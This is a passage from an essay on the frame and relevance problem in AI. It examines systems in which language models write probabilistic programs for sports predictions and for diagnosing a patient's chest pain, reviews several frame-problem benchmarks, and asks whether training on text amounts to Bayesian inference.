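Icard and Goodman had already worked out which submodel is best for a question, but only by comparing it with the full model. Wong and colleagues credit this work with showing that small models can stand in for large ones, but add that it does little to explain how a mind arrives at the small ones. Their own system has no full model, so it avoids the circularity in Icard and Goodman's theory but cannot measure how much accuracy it loses by leaving something out.

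### From sentences to a program

Suppose Kay beats Avery in the first match of a tug-of-war tournament but pulls a shoulder muscle while doing so. Who will win if they meet again? The system deals with a question like this in five stages:

1. **Parsing.** The language model translates each observation and question into a line of code. These lines use functions such as "beat" and "pulled a muscle" that don't exist yet, so a later stage has to define them.
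2. **Background knowledge.** The language model writes down in ordinary English what else matters. In one case it wrote that athletes differ in strength, that stronger ones probably try harder, and that a pulled muscle is rare and affects later matches.
3. **Dependency graph.** It lists the variables and what each depends on, which amounts to drawing the arrows of a Bayesian network. How hard an athlete pulls, for instance, depends on strength, effort and any earlier injury.
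4. **Program.** It turns all this into a probabilistic program, which makes random choices, so that each run produces one imaginary tournament. In one of these programs, an injured shoulder multiplies an athlete's strength by 0.7.
5. **Sampling.** The computer runs the program many times, discards every tournament that doesn't match the observations, and looks at what happens in the others. This method is called rejection sampling.

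A simplified version of Kay's case illustrates the sampling. Each athlete is equally likely to have a strength of 10 or 5, the stronger one wins, and a coin decides ties. Kay wins the first match in half of the imaginary tournaments, and the computer discards the rest. In half of the remaining tournaments, Kay has a strength of 10 and Avery 5, and in the other half they are equally strong. Without the injury, Kay would win the next match with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With the injury, Kay's strength drops to 7 or 3.5, and Kay wins only if Kay was stronger than Avery before the injury, so the probability is 0.5.

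The language model was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. At three of the stages the system has some means of judging what the language model has written:

| Stage | Candidates per run | How the system judges them |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 1 | The language model scores them, which makes no difference with only one |
| Background knowledge and dependency graph | 8 | The language model scores each pair, and the best one goes forward |
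| Program | 1 | The computer checks that it runs and returns answers |
| Sampling | 1,000 samples, or 500 in the third experiment | No scoring |

The choice among eight drafts of background knowledge matters most for the relevance problem, because every later step depends on what the chosen draft contains. The language model makes this choice itself, guided by examples in its instructions. It doesn't calculate a posterior for any draft or estimate how much an answer would change if a variable were missing. Wong and colleagues' general proposal allows for a score that weighs expected accuracy against the amount of computation required, but their working version doesn't include one.

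### Three sports

Wong and colleagues tested the system on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. A typical story gives the results of a few matches and is followed by eight questions. Three are about how strong particular athletes are, three about how much effort they made in a certain match (or how well they shot, in the biathlon), and two about who would win a new match. People gave five answers to each question on a sliding scale, so they could show how unsure they were.

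| Experiment | Judges | Stories | What they read besides the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 18 | A full explanation of which factors matter and how they combine |
| 2 | 80 | 18 | A short description that only names the main factors |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | A short description, plus a new detail made up by somebody else |

The third experiment left out the biathlon. For its new details, Wong and colleagues asked 20 other people to act as sports commentators and add something that would change their own prediction. These people mentioned energy drinks, beginners who had hardly ever been in a canoe, and Kay's shoulder.

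For comparison, Llama-3.1-70B also answered the questions without writing a program, sometimes immediately and sometimes after reasoning in words. For the first two experiments, Wong and colleagues wrote a probabilistic model of each sport by hand. They couldn't do this for the third because their models had no variable for an energy drink, the limitation they wanted to overcome.

The system's answers generally matched people's about as well as the answers of one random half of the participants matched those of the other half, in both average and spread. This is encouraging, but people disagreed with one another quite a lot, so a model didn't have to be very precise to do this well.

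The language model on its own usually matched people's answers less closely. The gap was largest in the third experiment. It was also larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, which earlier published psychology studies had used and which may therefore have been in Llama's training data. There was hardly any gap for the biathlon, and Wong and colleagues suspect this is because their participants didn't know the sport well enough.

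Without a program, the language model often gave too much weight to a surprising result. In one canoeing story, an athlete usually lost to teams that included a certain rival but beat the rival once. People judged the athlete to be weaker than average, while the language model rated the athlete as particularly strong and predicted another win. A probabilistic program is less likely to make this mistake because it has to weigh the one win against all the losses and the chance that somebody wasn't trying.

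This is good evidence that writing down a model and calculating inside it helped Llama-3.1-70B to reason like people, but weaker evidence that the system can find what is relevant. In the third experiment, a commentator mentioned the energy drink, and the system only had to work out how it would affect a tug-of-war. That is much easier than thinking of energy drinks unprompted. Wong and colleagues also discarded comments from people who had not changed their predictions in the intended direction, keeping 9 of 81. Every detail they kept was therefore one that its writer considered relevant, and the experiment never tested whether the system would ignore an irrelevant one.

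The instructions also gave the language model a lot of help. Before it wrote a program for tug-of-war, it saw complete programs for canoe racing and the biathlon. In all three sports, one fixed trait and one that varies from match to match together determine the result. Wong and colleagues report that the new programs often stuck too closely to these examples. The system could rearrange the parts it had seen but had trouble inventing new ones. Its answers were also almost the same in the first two experiments, whereas people's answers about canoe racing changed when they had to fill in the details themselves.

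The most striking failure involved time. Until Wong and colleagues added an example with a function for ordering events, the system could not handle details like an athlete being fast until an injury in the fourth match. In the simplified version of Kay's case, if the program also applies the injury to the first match, Kay could have won that match only with a strength of 10 against Avery's 5, because the injury reduces 10 to 7, which beats 5 but not 10, and 5 to 3.5, which beats neither. Every sampled tournament in which Kay won the first match therefore has a strong Kay and a weak Avery. The injury should lower the probability that Kay wins again from 0.75 to 0.5, but this mistake makes the program raise it to 1, even though the Bayesian part of the calculation is still correct.

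### Sean's chest pain

Medicine is a harder test, because a doctor has to decide which illnesses to consider. Collins, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Model Synthesis Architectures*, adapted the system for diagnosis, using a slightly newer Llama model. They invented four descriptions of a patient named Sean, who has chest pain and feels light-headed. The first includes only these symptoms. In the second he is over 60 and doesn't exercise, and in the third he is a teenage athlete. In the fourth he is again a teenage athlete, but his chest also makes a clicking or crunching noise, which can be a sign of a collapsed lung.

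The numbers in the second and third columns below come from one of the programs for the clicking noise. The last column shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to them if we ignore Sean's other symptoms.

| Ailment | Prior weight for a teenage athlete | Probability of the noise | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports injury | 0.1 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.01 | 0.9 | 30% |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.01 | 3% |
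| Heart attack | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.03% |

The weights don't add up to 1, so the computer rescales them, which gives a collapsed lung a prior of about 5 percent. The clicking noise raises this to 30 percent. The main advantage of having a program is that a doctor can read it, change a number she disagrees with and run the calculation again. She might well object to the 0.01 for "other", because nobody knows how often an unspecified ailment makes a chest click. This is the old difficulty with the catch-all hypothesis. Replacing 0.01 with 0.5 raises the probability of "other" to 63 percent and lowers that of a collapsed lung to 11 percent.

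Collins and colleagues had the system write 20 programs for each of the four descriptions, and 42 of the 80 worked. A collapsed lung appeared in 4 of the 10 working programs for the fourth description and in none of the 32 for the other three. So the language model included an unlikely illness only when the description mentioned an unusual symptom, which is the kind of selection the tea-making robot couldn't make with the spoon.

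But six of the ten programs left out a collapsed lung, even though they were about a clicking chest. In those six, no test result could raise its probability. Collins and colleagues weighted the programs equally when combining them, so if the four that included a collapsed lung each made it 30 percent likely, the combined figure would be 12 percent. That figure depends partly on how often the language model included a collapsed lung, which isn't evidence about Sean.

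A Bayesian could improve on equal weights by favouring the programs that make the symptoms more probable. The probability of a clicking noise is about 0.14 in the program above, and would be about 0.11 without the collapsed lung. If the ten programs differed only in this respect, weighting them by these probabilities would raise the combined figure from 12 to about 14 percent. The improvement is small here, but updating can help choose between models once somebody has written them.

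One of the paper's authors, a physician, found the results generally sensible, especially for the two descriptions of a teenager, but thought the probabilities were much too high for heart attacks in the first two descriptions and for "other", which was also useless as a diagnosis. Different programs use "other" to mean different things, so adding up its probabilities can combine several illnesses that are listed by name elsewhere.

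A program could pass the check and run without using the symptoms. In some programs, the language model had marked the lines containing the symptoms as comments, which a computer skips. Collins and colleagues wrote a patch to restore those lines.

The case study shows that the method can produce a readable model of a medical problem and that the list of illnesses changes with the description. It doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody compared the probabilities with real patients' outcomes. Four descriptions are also too few to show how often the system overlooks something important. The system's instructions also included a worked example of another diagnosis, with a list of possible causes and a place for "other".

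### Frame problems as tests

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave language models a task closer to the original frame problem. The model is asked to imagine being a guide in a city where ten things are going on, including a car broken down in the street, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, a shopping mall giving away ice cream, and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. It then learns that a path near the café is closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum.

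Oka ran this test five times on each of 13 models or model versions. GPT-4o graded the answers out of 60 for qualities such as picking out relevant information and adapting to the news. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small open models scored between 0 and 28.

The larger models plainly had some ability to separate relevant facts, such as a collapsing building, from irrelevant ones, such as a flower bed. But the test is easy in the most important respect, because the models only have to choose which of ten facts to ignore. Dennett's third robot, which ran out of time because its list was endless, could have done that. The test also has no map, so there is no correct route, and the scores depend on the judgments of a single language model, which graded its own answers as well as those of other models. Oka acknowledges that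 the grading needs checking against human judges.

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested the logical frame problem instead. Their tasks describe a small world, such as a stack of blocks or some trucks and crates, followed by a series of up to 19 actions. The language model then answers questions about the result. Wu and Liu compared asking the questions directly with having the model carry out one action at a time and write out the state of every object after each. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

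| Task | GPT-4o, asked directly | GPT-4o, one action at a time | DeepSeek-V3, asked directly | DeepSeek-V3, one action at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks: does the plan reach its goal? | 88.7 | 100 | 95.6 | 100 |
| Depots: what is the final state? | 73.7 | 94.7 | 76.3 | 81.6 |
| Mystery: what do the actions change? | 45.5 | 91.3 | 52.2 | 100 |
| Visitall: what is the final state? | 80.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 69.2 |

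Going one action at a time usually helped, often a great deal. This approach did worse at tracking the state of the Visitall world, possibly because the description lists every connection between places and the language model had to process the whole description at each step. Wu and Liu's method copies out all the facts every time, which Reiter's default rule avoids.

Wu and Liu also looked at what went wrong. Sometimes an object that had nothing to do with an action changed anyway, which violates the common sense law of inertia. Sometimes the language model missed an indirect effect, as with the spoon in the tea-cup. When it moved one block off another, for example, it didn't record that the lower block now had nothing on top of it. Wu and Liu don't count how often each kind of error occurred, so we can't tell which matters most. They also found, and partly corrected, mistakes in the answers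 that came with one set of tasks.

All these tests used models well behind the best of late 2026, so those models' failures are a poor guide to what language models can do now. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested newer models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, for which a model has to gather the background information itself. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent of the available marks.

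In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the key findings.

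Picking out the key findings is very close to Glymour's question of what is relevant, and here nobody had narrowed the material to ten sentences about a city. So even the best models seem to judge relevance less well when the task is open-ended. But the comparison is with skilled researchers, and most people would probably struggle to meet that standard too. A model can also lose marks on such tasks for reasons unrelated to relevance.

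### Has learning from text solved the problem?

One could conclude that relevance is no longer much of a problem in practice. Llama learned the connection between clicking chests and collapsed lungs from text, without being given a rule for it. It learned an enormous number of other connections the same way, and it can use them without going through its knowledge item by item. Chow thought that people find relevant information quickly because their knowledge is well organised, and training seems to organise a network's knowledge in some similar way.

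Networks also weaken Fodor's argument that a computer would be hopelessly slow if it had to draw on all its knowledge. Llama-3.1-70B has about 70 billion adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, and it uses practically all of them for every word it produces. This is fast enough for conversation because computers can do most of the arithmetic in parallel. All the network's knowledge can influence the next word, but the network doesn't check each fact for relevance the way Dennett's third robot did.

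Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, are more skeptical. In one example, someone asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. A language model suggests a weak battery or thick engine oil and settles on the battery. They argue that it is repeating the way people explain such things, without working out the cause. It produces plausible explanations but cannot check them, and it may do badly in situations unlike anything in its training.

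Later evidence has weakened this criticism in one respect. An internal Claude model found, on its own, a faster 3-SAT algorithm that no published text contained, so it had to find the relevant ideas among everything it knew about mathematics. Floridi and colleagues could reply that a proof checker verified the result, and they do accept that language models can be useful sources of hypotheses when something else checks them. But they would then be conceding that a model can find the right idea, and the relevance problem has always been about finding it rather than checking it.

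For everyday subjects, then, learning from text seems to have largely solved the problem in practice. A current model would be unlikely to forget the spoon. Epoch's results suggest that this is less true of open-ended research. A machine that usually finds what is relevant can also still miss it in a particular case, as six of Sean's ten programs did.

This success doesn't show that Bayesian updating can account for relevance. In the sports and medicine systems, updating starts only after the language model has chosen the variables. It can't add an illness that the program omits or detect that an injury is affecting the wrong match. A separate part that doesn't use Bayes' rule supplies the hypotheses and the evidence, as the critics would expect. Wong and colleagues turned to language models because a fixed Bayesian model couldn't handle new considerations.

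If a machine can find relevant facts without updating over a list of hypotheses, then there is another way to find them, but a Bayesian method might still work. Llama's knowledge could also be Bayesian in some less obvious sense.

### Is the training itself Bayesian?

A Bayesian can argue that it is, because a network that learns to predict text perfectly will behave as if it were updating. Coins make this easy to see. Suppose we train a network on millions of sequences of tosses. Half come from coins that land heads with probability 0.4, and half from coins that do so with probability 0.7. Nobody tells the network that there are two kinds of coin. Among the sequences that start with heads, the share in which the second toss is also heads is

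(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.325 / 0.55 ≈ 0.59

Someone who knew about both kinds of coin and updated on the first toss would get the same answer. Her probability for the 0.7 coin would rise from 0.5 to about 0.64, and her probability of heads on the next toss from 0.55 to 0.59.

Training pushes the network towards this answer. The usual penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually came next. On average, this penalty is equal to

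an unavoidable amount + KL(true shares || network's predictions)

where KL is the divergence that Icard and Goodman used to compare models. It is smallest when the network's predictions match the true shares. The network can therefore end up giving Bayesian answers without containing anything that looks like a list of hypotheses, a prior or a likelihood. If text works in the same way, a language model that thinks of a collapsed lung may be doing a kind of Bayesian inference after all, with the mixture of situations in its training text as the prior.

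The mathematics is right, and it shows that reasoning can be Bayesian even if the hypotheses aren't written down anywhere. But it describes a perfect predictor, and actual networks may be far from perfect in just the cases that matter here. If a kind of situation makes up one billionth of the training text, an error of one bit there adds only a billionth of a bit to the average penalty. Training therefore does very little to directly correct the network's predictions about rare situations, and nothing for situations that never occur in the text. The network may still predict both well if what it learned elsewhere carries over in the right way, but that depends on how the network is built and trained, which the argument about the penalty doesn't cover.

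The sports experiments give the argument a rough test. A good approximate Bayesian reasoner about athletes should handle a single surprising win sensibly without writing a program, and Llama-3.1-70B did not. It did better when it wrote a program and a separate algorithm did the updating, so it could apparently describe the updating better than it could carry it out. A stronger model might well pass this test.

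Even a perfect predictor of text would be updating about what kind of document this is and what its author is likely to say next, and only indirectly about who is the better canoeist. If people who write about canoe races tend to exaggerate the importance of one upset, the most accurate prediction of what they will write will contain the same exaggeration.

A more serious difficulty is that the Bayesian reading, taken strictly, brings the old problem back. Suppose the network trained on only the two kinds of coin is now given tosses from the coin that alternates. If it behaves exactly like a Bayesian with those two hypotheses, it will do as badly as the woman who watched that coin for 100 tosses. A network trained on a wide range of text will probably detect the alternation at once, because that text contained thousands of alternating patterns. On the Bayesian reading, the training text gave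 it a better prior.

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and they had already decided what was worth mentioning. Someone who describes making tea might mention the spoon in the cup but not today's date. A network can learn a great deal about relevance from millions of such choices, much as a child learns from adults. It can then combine what it has learned in ways that nobody has written down. Describing this as Bayesian inference may be accurate, but the prior already reflects people's judgments of relevance, and the description doesn't explain how people made those judgments.
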